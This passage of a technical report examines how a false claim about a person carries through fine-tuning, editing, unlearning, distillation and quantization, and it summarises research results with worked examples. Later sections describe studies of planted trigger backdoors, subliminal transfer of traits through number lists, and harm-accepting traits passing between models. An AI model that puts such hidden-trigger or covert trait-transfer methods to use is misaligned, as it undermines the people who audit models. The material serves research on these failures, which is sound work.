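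2. GPT-3.5 split each biography into single claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma was born in 1951".
3. A second model checked each claim against the person's Wikipedia article, and the biography's score was the share of claims that the article supported.
4. For each person, they paired up the ten biographies, which gives 45 pairs, and marked the higher-scoring one in each pair as better. They then trained with DPO.

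For each pair, DPO reduces this loss:

loss = −log σ( β [ log( p(better) / p₀(better) ) − log( p(worse) / p₀(worse) ) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model being trained assigns to a biography, and p₀ is the probability that a saved copy of the starting model assigns to it. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how close the model stays to the copy.

A second version needed no reference text. The researchers turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers, and scored the claim by the share of answers that agreed with one another.

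| Model and training | Correct facts per biography | Wrong facts per biography |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 1, ordinary fine-tuning | 13.78 | 12.16 |
| Llama 1, claims checked against Wikipedia | 14.81 | 3.75 |
| Llama 1, claims scored by agreement | 10.59 | 2.94 |
| Llama 2, ordinary fine-tuning | 12.19 | 5.19 |
| Llama 2, claims checked against Wikipedia | 17.06 | 2.00 |
| Llama 2, claims scored by agreement | 11.31 | 2.06 |

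Human fact-checkers confirmed the improvement, rating 58.2% of the facts in Llama 1's biographies as correct after ordinary fine-tuning and 84.6% after the Wikipedia version.

The 59 test subjects were not in the training data, so the models can't have learned new facts about them there. They must have become better at stating what they already stored and less inclined to make things up. This is strong evidence that preference tuning reduces fabrications, but the tuning may do little to correct false beliefs. The agreement version would reward "Brno", because a model that gives the same wrong answer 93% of the time gets a score of about 0.93 for it.

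The Wikipedia version would mark "Brno" as wrong, provided the article has the right birthplace. But DPO learns from differences between the model's own biographies, and the more consistently a model repeats an error, the fewer differences there are to learn from. If each biography has a 0.93 probability of giving Brno, the chance that all ten give it is 0.93¹⁰, or 48%, and then no pair differs on the birthplace. If Tampere has a probability of 0.02, the chance that at least one of the ten gives it is only 18%.

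The company could write the better biography itself, but *FLAME* (2024) reports that training models on their own output appears to be crucial for making them more accurate, in both ordinary fine-tuning and DPO. The gains may also be narrow. *Beyond Under-Alignment* (2024) tested preference methods by tuning Llama 3 8B on biographies. Nearly all of them improved the model's biographies, but nearly all did poorly on other kinds of factual question.

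The choice of measure also matters because a model can raise its accuracy by leaving out claims. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) scores biographies of 50 people by the share of claims that are correct, and skips any biography that makes no claims. *Factuality on Demand* (2026), which trains a model to write biographies at a requested level of accuracy, counts the facts as well as measuring their accuracy. If a biography of Tolvamäki no longer mentions his birthplace, the model may still answer "Brno" to a direct question.

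### Editing errors that models really made

Many editing studies insert false answers or use questions that the model can already answer. On three common datasets, for instance, Llama 2 7B got between 37% and 61% of the answers right before any editing. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, therefore built a benchmark, HalluEditBench, from errors that models really made. They turned Wikidata facts on 26 topics into questions, put them to three models of 7 or 8 billion weights, and kept the ones each model got wrong. They then corrected about 2,000 errors per model and asked:

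- the original question;
- the same fact in another form (reworded, yes-or-no, multiple choice or reversed);
- questions of two to six steps that depend on the fact;
- questions about the same subject whose answers should not change;
- follow-up questions, over ten turns, that told the model its answer was wrong.

Fine-tuning a single layer fixed only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral on the original question, although this method scores nearly 100% on the older datasets. MEMIT's score fell similarly. ROME and LoRA did better, but the two most successful methods, GRACE and in-context editing, leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE keeps corrections in a separate lookup table and changes the model's internal vectors when a question matches an entry. In-context editing puts the right fact in the prompt.

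Every method except in-context editing improved answers to other forms of the original question only slightly or made them worse. GRACE, which had the best results on the original question, lowered the scores on all the other forms. On multi-step questions, most edited models did worse than before the correction. Edits also changed answers about unrelated facts on the same subject, and in Llama 3 and Mistral, all but two methods changed more than 60% of these answers. A company that corrects Tolvamäki's birthplace could therefore introduce an error about his bridges.

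Even the score on the original question depends on how the answer is marked. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested six methods of correcting Llama 2 7B Chat on questions it had failed, including one about whom the photographer Grete Stern married. The methods succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with about 96% in earlier research. The earlier tests usually fed the model the right answer as it went along. To check for "Horacio Coppola", such a test supplies "Horacio" regardless of what the model has just produced, then has the model predict the next word. It also stops the output at the length of the right answer, which hides any false statement that follows.

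ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time under realistic marking, and GRACE succeeded 1.2% of the time. Yang and colleagues found that models edited with GRACE often gave the right answer and then added wrong information. Differences in marking may explain why GRACE comes first in one study and last in the other. The average success rate fell to about 10% when the researchers made 1,000 edits one after another.

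Later work has not settled whether edits change more than a model's response to particular words. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) argues that an edit can succeed through a shortcut, and that benchmarks miss this because they leave out negative cases. A builder could test for a shortcut by asking the model where Tolvamäki's colleagues were born and checking whether it always answers Tampere. *Safe Error Correction for Language Models* (2026) describes a small component that adjusts a frozen model's output. All 60 questions in its main test also appear in the training data, and the 120 reworded versions only add phrases such as "Can you answer:". The paper acknowledges that neither test measures whether the corrections generalise.

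### Unlearning a person

Unlearning is meant to remove information a model has stored without replacing it. That may be enough for someone the model falsely accuses. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, tested unlearning on 200 of the most famous people on Wikipedia, with 13,131 questions about them and 11,379 about closely related facts. For example, a model that has unlearned Stephen King should no longer be able to name the author of *The Shining* but should still be able to name the actor who plays Jack Torrance in the film.

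Researchers have compared several methods for making a model forget what it knows about a person. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training, so that text about the person becomes less probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the model to prefer invented text about the person to its real knowledge. Negative preference optimization is a version of DPO that uses only the "worse" examples, and it makes them less probable in a more controlled way than gradient ascent does. Refusal training teaches the model to reply "I do not know the answer". A prompt can also instruct the model to behave as if it had forgotten, without changing any weights.

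The table gives results for Llama 3 8B after unlearning one person at a time, averaged over 100 people. Scores measure how much of the right answer appears in the output. Lower scores are better in the first three columns, and higher scores are better in the last.

| Method | Fill in the blank | Direct question | Question designed to get around unlearning | Related facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9 | 76.4 | 77.7 | 90.7 |
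| Gradient ascent | 39.1 | 31.6 | 46.7 | 79.0 |
| Negative preference optimization | 33.4 | 21.0 | 24.8 | 72.6 |
| DPO | 46.3 | 38.5 | 41.6 | 55.2 |
| Refusal training | 72.7 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 67.4 |
| Prompt instruction | 26.2 | 1.9 | 10.3 | 55.7 |

Refusal training almost passed when the test used only direct questions. But the model could still complete most of the fill-in-the-blank prompts, so it had mainly learned not to answer questions. The prompt instruction did best on Llama 3 but much worse on the smaller Phi-3, where the overall score fell only from 51.8 to 36.0.

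In the examples that Jin and colleagues examined, refusal training and the prompt instruction usually made the model decline to answer, while the other three methods tended to produce a different wrong answer. Unlearning an accusation by one of those three methods could therefore lead to another accusation. Training on invented text also made Llama 3 less accurate in general, lowering its score on trivia questions from 53.5 to 25.8.

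Removing a model's knowledge of many people at once is harder. With gradient ascent, the model began to break down when researchers targeted 30 people together, but refusal training was more stable.

These experiments removed true facts about celebrities, and the researchers kept only questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly. A false claim that appears on only forty pages might be easier to remove, but the benchmark doesn't test that. Removed facts may also return. *RepSelect* (2026) tests this by making a model unlearn ten of the *RWKU* celebrities and then training it on half of the passages used for the unlearning. A later builder could accidentally cause the same kind of relearning by fine-tuning on news archives that repeat the false claim. Distilling the unlearned model into a new one is a possible defence.

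### A correction that holds for one question

Suppose the rail company fine-tunes its derivative to answer "Tampere" to the question "Where was Marek Tolvamäki born?", and then runs five checks. The results here are invented, but the research makes each kind of failure plausible.

| Request | Output |
|---|---|
| Where was Marek Tolvamäki born? | Tampere |
| Which city is Tolvamäki originally from? | Brno |
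| Which bridge engineers were born in Tampere? | Several names, but not Tolvamäki |
| In which country is the city where Tolvamäki was born? | The Czech Republic |
| Write a short biography of Marek Tolvamäki. | "A Czech-born engineer who grew up in Brno…" |

The second request paraphrases the first. *Hallucination-R1* (2026) is about this kind of failure, in which a model answers the original question correctly but a paraphrase wrongly. The third request fails because of the reversal curse.

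The fourth needs two steps, from Tolvamäki to Tampere and from Tampere to Finland. If the forty pages also described him as Czech, the model may skip the first step, because it could have stored the country separately. Huang and colleagues suspect something similar, since their unedited models could answer some multi-step questions despite failing the single-step questions they depend on.

In the biography, nothing directs the model to the corrected sentence. The biography may begin with "Czech-born", which was never part of the correction. The model then predicts the birthplace from text that includes this phrase, which fits "Brno" better than "Tampere".

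The company should therefore train on many kinds of text that give or imply the right birthplace, including biographies, reversed statements and questions about the country, and should keep some wordings back for testing. Slocum and colleagues' results with varied synthetic documents give this some support, but those documents implanted false claims, so using the method for corrections is another inference from the reverse case.

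### Fixing derivatives that already exist

Suppose the parent's developer corrects the parent instead. If W is a grid of the parent's original weights, the corrected parent has W + F, where F is the fix. The rail company built its derivative from the old version, so its file contains W + D, where D is the change from fine-tuning. Publishing W + F does not change that file. No study seems to have measured how often such fixes reach a parent's derivatives.

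The company has three main options. The first is to download the corrected parent and repeat the fine-tuning. This requires the original data and the most computing, and the correction can fade during the new training, as Cheng and colleagues found with edits. Self-distillation is useful here because the parent now has the right answer. If the company used LoRA and kept the added weights separate, it can try loading them onto the corrected parent without retraining. However, it would have to test the combination, because it trained those weights to work with the original parent's weights, W, not the corrected weights, W + F.

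The second option is to reapply the fix to the existing derivative. This takes less work, but adding F to the derivative's weights may not be enough. In the ROME example, W had the rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), F had the rows (−0.2, −0.8) and (0.2, 0.8), and Tolvamäki's key was (1, 1). Suppose the company's fine-tuning left W alone but changed earlier layers, so that his key is now (1, 0.3). W + F returns (0.56, 0.44), and the answer is still Brno. It is safer to calculate a new edit for the derivative, or to fine-tune it on the same corrected documents, and then repeat all the tests.

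The third option is to supply the right fact when someone asks. Software can look for Tolvamäki's name in the question and add a checked note to the prompt. One file of notes can serve every model the company runs, and the company can update it within minutes. The HalluEditBench results favour this method on reworded questions and, by a small margin, on questions with several steps, but the model often abandoned the fact when the user objected. A simple search for the name would also miss relevant questions that don't contain it, such as one about engineers born in Tampere.

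It makes sense for the rail company to add a note now and retrain the model at the next release. A company that publishes its weights can't rely on notes, because people who download the model get the error but not the notes. It has to correct the weights and then test each file it publishes, because rounding could undo a narrow correction.

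## Distillation into a new model

Fine-tuning and editing start from the parent's weights, so the derivative begins with everything the parent has stored about a person. A distilled student has its own weights, which the parent, now the teacher, affects only through the text it writes or the probabilities it assigns. A builder who knows what the student was trained on can therefore partly predict which of the teacher's errors will pass to the student.

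### Two losses and one question

Suppose the teacher, asked where Tolvamäki was born, gives the false answer Brno a probability of 0.70, the correct answer Tampere 0.20 and Prague 0.10. To simplify the arithmetic, this example treats each city as a single token and ignores other answers.

In sequence distillation, the student would ideally match the teacher's probabilities for whole answers. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, write this loss as

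loss = −Σ p_T(y) log p_S(y)

where the sum covers every possible answer y to the question, p_T is the teacher's probability and p_S the student's. Nobody can add up every possible text, so builders usually have the teacher write one answer, y*, and minimise −log p_S(y*). This is ordinary next-token training on text that the teacher happens to have written. If the teacher writes k answers, the loss is the average of −log p_S over all k.

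Logit distillation compares the probabilities one token at a time. Here the full sum is possible, because the vocabulary is finite:

KL = Σ p_T(v) log( p_T(v) / p_S(v) )

The sum covers every token v and is zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. If the student starts with Brno at 0.10, Tampere at 0.30 and Prague at 0.60, the loss is 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.10) + 0.20 × ln(0.20/0.30) + 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.60), or 1.36 − 0.08 − 0.18 = 1.10. If the student is trained on the single answer "Brno" instead of the teacher's probabilities, the loss is −ln 0.10 = 2.30.

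The two methods pull the student towards different end points:

| What the student trains on | Brno | Tampere | Prague |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, which is Brno (70% chance) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One answer, which is Tampere (20% chance) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| One answer, which is Prague (10% chance) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten answers: seven Brno, two Tampere, one Prague | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

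With one answer, the student becomes certain of whatever came up. Usually that makes it more confident of the error than its teacher was, but one time in five it gets the right answer by luck, and one time in ten it gets a new error. Ten answers bring the student close to the teacher, though the number of Brnos will vary, usually between five and nine. The full probabilities remove the luck altogether. The student ends up 70% sure of Brno every time, so Brno is always its most probable answer. Logit distillation therefore passes on this error more reliably, while a single answer passes it on less reliably but with more confidence. (If the teacher always writes its most probable token, even a single answer is always Brno.)

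Real students don't reach these end points exactly, and a student given one answer per prompt can still get several answers about the same fact. If fifty prompts ask about Tolvamäki in different ways, the student is trained on about 35 answers of Brno and 10 of Tampere. The problem is worst for people who come up only once or twice, and they are likely to be the obscure ones.

Cui and Pei tested the effect by distilling GPT-2 into ten smaller students on biomedical questions. After training on one teacher answer per question, the students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. With more teacher answers, the students' answers became slightly closer in meaning to the reference answers, scoring 0.319 with one teacher answer, 0.346 with three and 0.353 with five, where 1 means the same meaning. The students' variation also followed the teacher's more closely (R² rose from 0.071 to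 0.138). But these are tiny, old models, and in another of the paper's experiments the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, so training on a single answer doesn't always reduce variation.

### When the training text is right and the teacher is wrong

Builders often combine logit distillation with ordinary training on the text. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, use the standard mixture

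loss = (1 − α) × (−log p_S of the actual next token) + α × KL

where α is between 0 and 1. Suppose the text correctly reads "Tolvamäki was born in Tampere". The student's best probability for Tampere is then (1 − α) + 0.20α, and for Brno it is 0.70α. Brno comes out ahead only if α is above 2/3. With a surer teacher, which gives Brno 0.93 and Tampere 0.02, the threshold falls to about 0.52. At α = 0.5, the setting that He and colleagues found best for ordinary distillation, the correct text would win by just 0.51 to 0.465.

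Even a teacher without a false belief can slow a student's learning of facts. He and colleagues distilled OLMo 2 chat models into a student with a billion weights during mid-training, a stage between pretraining and post-training. The student improved at reasoning but learned facts more slowly than it did with ordinary next-token training. By that stage it had learned most of the facts its teacher was sure of, and for the rest the teacher spread its probability across many possible answers. For the facts the teacher was least certain about, distillation pushed the student towards the right answer about half as strongly as ordinary training would have.

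One proposed remedy is to use the teacher only on the tokens where it is most confident and to train the student on the text itself everywhere else. That should help with an obscure person about whom the teacher is guessing. It could backfire when the teacher holds a firm false belief, because tokens are chosen by confidence alone, and the teacher would still be used where it gives the false answer "Brno" a probability of 0.93.

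### Training text that repeats the error

Machine translation provides good evidence of how closely students copy their teachers. In *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation*, Dankers and Raunak (2025) trained large teachers on 12 to 48 million sentence pairs, had each teacher translate the source sentences, and trained a smaller student on those translations. They also trained a baseline of the student's size on the original translations.

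The student was trained on an original translation only where the teacher had reproduced it word for word, which happened for 18.4% of them. The student still reproduced 3.4% more of the originals exactly than the baseline, which had been trained on all of them. Extractive memorization, in which a model outputs the memorised translation when given at most three quarters of the source sentence, was 57% more common among the student's exact matches than among the baseline's. For example, the Polish for "national team of Trinidad and Tobago" was enough to produce "Trinidad and Tobago national football team", although the source did not mention football.

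Students also hallucinated more than the baselines. They got stuck repeating a phrase 31% more often on average, but this varied widely between language pairs and did not happen for Polish to English.

Students reproduced very little of what the teacher had translated with low confidence, and they translated poor-quality sentence pairs better than the teacher did. If facts behave the same way, a firm false belief should pass to the student more easily than a fabrication, in which the teacher has little confidence. Dankers and Raunak also briefly fine-tuned the teacher on high-quality examples before it generated the students' training data, which reduced the students' repetitive output by 59%.

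A planted error gives a cleaner measure of the rate. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ErrOPD*, fine-tuned teachers to leave the last item off an eight-item list about 20% of the time. The students almost never made this mistake before training on the teachers' text, but made it in 19% to 23% of samples afterward, as expected from the table above for a student that sees many answers.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) seem at first to have found the opposite. They had a model write 16 solutions to each of 3,000 mathematics problems, then trained some student models only on the 22,222 correct solutions and others only on the 25,778 wrong ones. On mathematics tests, the students trained on wrong solutions were 97.7% as accurate as those trained on correct ones. They also improved on the problems whose wrong solutions they were trained on. One student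 with 4 billion weights rose from about 13% to 34.6% on those problems, compared with 36.4% for its counterpart trained on correct solutions.

The difference is probably that a student can learn sound reasoning steps from a wrong solution and then work out the right answer itself, but it can't work out where Tolvamäki was born by reasoning. Wrong solutions to one problem may also end in several different answers, whereas a teacher with a false belief writes "Brno" nearly every time. Yu and colleagues draw a similar distinction between reasoning behaviour and factual knowledge, and conclude that their students mainly learned the behaviour.

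Their result shouldn't reassure a builder whose reasoning data mentions real people. A solution that begins "Tolvamäki was born in Brno, which is in the Czech Republic" could teach a student model that claim about Tolvamäki's birthplace along with step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy is a weak check for this, because a student that gets 34.6% of the problems right gets nearly two thirds wrong, and some of its wrong answers may be repeated from its training data.

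### When the student writes and the teacher grades

In on-policy distillation, which developers now use widely, the student writes the answers and the teacher scores every token. The usual loss is the reverse KL:

reverse KL = Σ p_S(v) log( p_S(v) / p_T(v) )

The student's probability now comes first, so an answer that the student almost never gives hardly affects the loss. Li and colleagues worked out how hard each loss pushes a student towards an error when there are only two options. If the teacher makes the error with probability q and the student with probability p, the push is proportional to

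- q − p for the KL used in logit distillation (the forward KL)
- p(1 − p)(logit q − logit p) for the reverse KL, where logit p = ln( p / (1 − p) )

With q = 0.70 for Brno and a student at p = 0.001, the forward push is 0.699 and the reverse push is 0.0077, about 90 times weaker. (The formula gets the direction right but, as Li and colleagues found, not the actual speed.)

In experiments with a planted list error, 42 steps of training with the forward KL raised the error rate by 13 to 23 percentage points, while the reverse KL raised it by less than 0.05 points. But the reverse KL only delayed the error. Over 210 steps, three of eight runs with one student model picked it up. A version of that student that already made the error in just 0.11% of samples adopted it within 42 steps.

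Tang and Yang (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, found the same split for facts. They trained teacher models on random tables of digits, which a student can only memorise, and then distilled the teachers into students. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen student answered 10.95% of the questions correctly after training with the reverse KL and 54.10% with the forward KL. A small Gemma 2 student scored 32.95% with the reverse KL and 94.10% with the forward KL. They also fine-tuned a teacher on 809 questions about events and facts from 2026, and it then scored 84.55% on them. After reverse-KL distillation on the same questions, the student scored 9.64%, slightly below its initial 11.25%.

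So this method should be slow to give a student an entirely new false belief. But if the student's own pretraining data included some of the same forty pages and the student already answers Brno 5% of the time, the teacher can reinforce that error.

Results from medicine are consistent with this. *HuluOPD* (2026) describes distilling specialist medical models into two small general ones, using questions without answer labels. When teacher and student were both wrong, the two students chose the teacher's wrong option 72% and 65% of the time, up from 55% and 44% before distillation. The students gained about ten times as much from the teachers' correct answers as they lost from the teachers' errors.

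The 72% is the closest figure in this literature to an inheritance rate, but it leaves out questions that the teacher got wrong and the student got right. If the student correctly answered a quarter of the questions the teacher got wrong, the inheritance rate would be 0.75 × 72% = 54%. The figures from before distillation matter just as much, since they show how often two models make the same mistake anyway. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) measures this baseline by training each student a second time without a teacher. The models classify particle collisions rather than recall facts about people, but in all 30 teacher–student pairs the distilled student repeated more of the teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher.

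Teachers can also pass on misplaced confidence. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) list overconfident hallucination among the ways distilled students fail, and trace such failures partly to teachers that favour wrong answers. They had small models answer questions repeatedly and checked which answers a larger teacher gave higher probability. On one set of difficult exam questions, Qwen teachers gave a wrong answer higher probability than a right one for 60% to 66% of prompts, and the largest teacher did worst. The figure for Gemma teachers was about 38%. After such training, a student that was unsure whether the answer was Tampere or Brno could become confident in Brno, the wrong answer.

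Training a student model on a teacher's probabilities can reduce overconfidence if the teacher is suitably unsure. In *Smoothing Out Hallucinations*, Nguyen, He and colleagues (2025) added this to ordinary fine-tuning, and the share of Llama 2's news summaries that were consistent with the article rose from 86.3% to 87.7% on one dataset and from 73.8% to 76.2% on another. The gains are small, and they are weak evidence about stored claims because the test measured whether summaries kept to an article the model was given.

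### Text that never mentions the person

Research on subliminal learning suggests that filtering out every document that names Tolvamäki may not always be enough. In the original experiments, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a teacher model a system prompt to love an animal, such as owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. A student fine-tuned only on these numbers then named that animal as its favourite more often. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in a small Qwen model.

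The transfer depended on the teacher and student coming from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley et al., 2026) reports that the love of owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) attributes this dependence to meaningless connections that models from the same base share. For example, other researchers found a model in which raising the probability of "owl" also raised that of "087". A teacher that loves owls would then write "087" slightly more often. To match those numbers, a student with the same connections has to shift its weights in a similar way, which makes "owl" more probable too. In a different base model, "087" might be connected to something else or to nothing.

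The limits of the effect are still disputed. The title of one of the papers attributes it to LoRA, while *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different base models if the prompts cover a broad enough range of subjects.

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) also found transfer between model families, using meaningful text. They made two versions of a Qwen teacher, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people in order to meet a business goal. Both answered the same science and mathematics questions, and the researchers kept only correct answers. A student from IBM's Granite family avoided the harmful option in 51.5% of test scenarios after learning from the less willing teacher, but in 28.1% after learning from the other. About 2% of the tokens accounted for much of the difference. The same student showed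 little effect with a Mistral teacher.

Preferences and attitudes like these affect many answers, whereas a claim about one engineer's birthplace affects very few. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) compared a broad property with a narrow one. For the broad property, they trained teachers on difficult science questions (GPQA) or school science questions (ARC). For the narrow one, they trained teachers to refuse any request containing a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic" or the number 86465. They then distilled each teacher into students of the same family, using either number lists or answers to unrelated general questions. The students learned either from sampled text or from the teacher's probabilities.

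The benchmark training passed in all four ways, even when the students saw only numbers. To check whether extra training alone would have raised the scores, Mansurov and colleagues repeated the distillation for one student with a clean teacher that had never trained on the test in question. The results from sampled text were:

| Test | Training text | Before distillation | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher |
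|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Numbers | 26.26% | 28.28% | 29.80% |
| GPQA | General answers | 26.26% | 26.26% | 31.31% |
| ARC | Numbers | 50.00% | 47.44% | 56.31% |
| ARC | General answers | 50.00% | 49.23% | 57.25% |

The control weakens the most surprising result. On GPQA with numbers, the clean teacher accounts for over half of the gain, and the remaining 1.52 points amount to three questions out of 198. Most experiments were also run only once. The ARC gains are larger, but that teacher had trained on different questions from those in the test, so the student can't have inherited memorised answers, though it may have become better at this type of question.

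Dubiński and colleagues saw something similar with an artificial task in which a model predicts the output of a random formula. A student trained on sampled text unrelated to the task learned to reply with four numbers, as the teacher did, but its numbers were no better than guesses. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for the same kind of text learned part of the formula.

The results for triggers were very different from those for the benchmarks. On average across all triggers and students, students trained on sampled text refused 1.7% of the requests that contained a trigger, slightly less than the 2.2% for models with no distillation. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities refused 20.5%. The highest figure was 85.5%, for a Gemma student trained on general questions, whose trigger was the common words "name", "difference" and "many".

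A false belief about one person resembles the trigger more than the benchmark. It affects the output only when the text involves his name or something closely connected with him, so it should barely affect sampled text about train tickets. Logit distillation is riskier because a rare name consists of several tokens, and some of them ("Marek", for instance) appear in other text, as the words of the Gemma trigger did. Tang and Yang also cite work showing that a teacher's probabilities can convey memorised associations that the student never saw. No one seems to have tested this with a claim about a named individual.

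In the closest experiment, which used a whole category of names, Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then distilled it into a student through lists of numbers. The student answered in French for 23.5% of the prompts with women's names and none of those with men's. The rate was 20.2% for women's names that the teacher had never trained on, so the student had learned something about the category and not just a list of names. The transfer required the teacher's probabilities or, in another version of the experiment, 4.5 million lists of sampled numbers.

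If a teacher model has stored an accusation against someone, filtering that person's name out of its sampled text could keep the accusation from reaching a student trained on that text. A general readiness to accuse people is closer to the attitudes in *Imprinting*, and filtering names might not keep it from the student.

### Errors that change on the way

Some properties reach the student in a different form. Mansurov and colleagues trained their teachers to refuse with one fixed sentence. None of the students produced that sentence word for word, even when they refused most of the requests, so a test that searched for it would have found nothing.

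Distillation can even change the meaning of a trait, so that the student picks up the topic but not the teacher's attitude toward it. In an experiment by Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, some teachers loved cats and others hated them, and the students saw only numbers. Asked which animal they loved, students of the cat-loving teachers said cats 42% of the time and students of the cat-hating teachers 39%, compared with 8% for the original model. The attitude did carry over for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and only 3% if the teacher hated it.

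If claims about people can lose their meaning in the same way, a teacher model that has learned to deny a false accusation might pass on the link between the person and the crime without the denial. This is speculation, since the experiments involved animals and colours.

Li and colleagues planted a wrong ten-token identifier in a teacher model. A student distilled from it with the forward KL stopped giving the right identifier but did not learn the teacher's wrong one. A long false answer about a person could have the same effect, leaving the student with a new error instead of the teacher's.

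### Distilling after unlearning

Distillation can also fail to transfer some of what the original model learned. Further training can bring back what a model has unlearned, so Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* whether distilling the model into new weights would prevent this.

In one experiment, researchers pretrained small models on either English and Korean or four kinds of arithmetic. They made the first group unlearn Korean and the second unlearn multiplication and division. They then trained students with random starting weights to match the unlearned models' probabilities, and fine-tuned all the models on the removed material to see how quickly they relearned it. The distilled students relearned it far more slowly than the models that had only gone through unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as models that had never seen it.

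Another of their experiments shows that starting from random weights made the difference. They trained two students to imitate an ideal teacher that had never seen Korean. One student started from random weights, and the other started as a model that knew Korean. Both ended up matching the teacher's output almost perfectly, but when the researchers then trained them on Korean, the student that had once known the language relearned it much faster.

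Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation:

starting weights = (1 − m) × unlearned weights + m × b × random noise

Here m sets how much of the old model to remove, from 0 for none to 1 for all, and b scales the noise. More damage takes more computing to repair but makes relearning slower. At the strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% as much computing.

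The method depends on how well the teacher has unlearned. One unlearning technique left the teacher with some skill at multiplication and division, and the student distilled from it resisted relearning less well. For Tolvamäki, the teacher would have to stop favouring Brno in biographies and answers to follow-up questions, as well as in answers to the direct question. Korean made up half of one model's pretraining data, so these results may not carry over to a claim learned from forty web pages. A single claim might be easier to keep out of the student, but teaching it again would also take much less text.

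A student pretrained on the forty pages is in the same position as the one that had once learned Korean. It could learn to imitate a teacher that no longer outputs "Brno" while its own weights still link Tolvamäki to Brno. Starting from fresh weights doesn't remove the risk either if the builder mixes in ordinary training on the original text. At α = 0.5, a page that gives Tolvamäki's birthplace as Brno pulls the student's probability for Brno towards 0.5, even if the teacher's probability is zero. To prevent this, the builder would have to remove those pages or train on that text with the teacher's probabilities alone.

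## Quantization

Unlike a distilled student, a quantized model keeps its parent's weights in rounded form, so whether "Brno" survives depends on the effect of rounding. The evidence is again indirect and comes from studies of true facts, unlearned text and model edits.

### What rounding does to a correction

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, give a standard rounding formula:

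Q(w) = Δ × round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

Here w is a weight, N is the number of bits and Δ is the step between neighbouring values. The software usually sets a separate step for each block of weights, based on the weight with the largest absolute value. If that weight is −0.8, the step at 4 bits is 0.8 / 8 = 0.1.

Suppose a correction to Tolvamäki's birthplace changes a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Rounding to the nearest 0.1 erases the correction, because both values become 0.4. If the new value is 0.46 instead, it rounds to 0.5 and the correction survives. At 8 bits the step is only 0.8 / 128 = 0.00625, so even the smaller correction survives, because 0.42 becomes 0.41875 and 0.44 becomes 0.4375.

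A tiny change to a weight can survive quantization if the weight is near a rounding boundary. When weights are rounded to the nearest 0.1, for example, a shift from 0.449 to 0.451 becomes a shift from 0.4 to 0.5. If weights are spread evenly between the boundaries, a change of 0.02 moves one weight in five, each by a full 0.1, so the average change is still 0.02. Quantization may therefore make a small correction spread over many weights uneven rather than erase it.

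Similar arithmetic suggests that a belief learned in pretraining should usually survive rounding. Suppose pretraining raised 10,000 weights by 0.01 each, which adds 100 to the model's score for Brno. Rounding moves each weight up or down by at most 0.05, and most of these errors cancel out. The typical total error is 0.029 × √10,000, or about 3, which leaves Brno far ahead (0.029 is the standard deviation of errors spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05). A late correction has to overcome the whole 100, and it may put the new answer ahead by only 2, because developers try to change a finished model as little as possible. An error of 3 can then put Brno back in front.

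This argument needs testing. The numbers are invented, and real rounding errors may not be independent. If the argument is right, most stored facts should survive quantization, the losses should mainly affect answers that score only slightly above the alternatives, and recent corrections should be lost more often than old beliefs.

### Recall of true facts

The first prediction mostly holds. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Through a Compressed Lens*, asked three models 9,696 questions about true facts before and after quantization with three common methods. Bitsandbytes rounds the weights directly, without sample text. AWQ uses sample text to find the weights that matter most and protects them. GPTQ rounds the weights in sequence and adjusts the remaining ones to compensate for the error.

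| Model | Before | Bitsandbytes, 8 bits | GPTQ, 8 bits | Bitsandbytes, 4 bits | AWQ, 4 bits | GPTQ, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.3% | 63.0% | 63.2% | 60.7% | 60.6% | 60.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 73.1% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 70.3% | 70.6% | 25.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.6% | 77.0% | – | 72.2% | 71.8% | 71.4% |

(The paper labels Llama's GPTQ result as 8-bit, but its list of models includes only a 4-bit version.)

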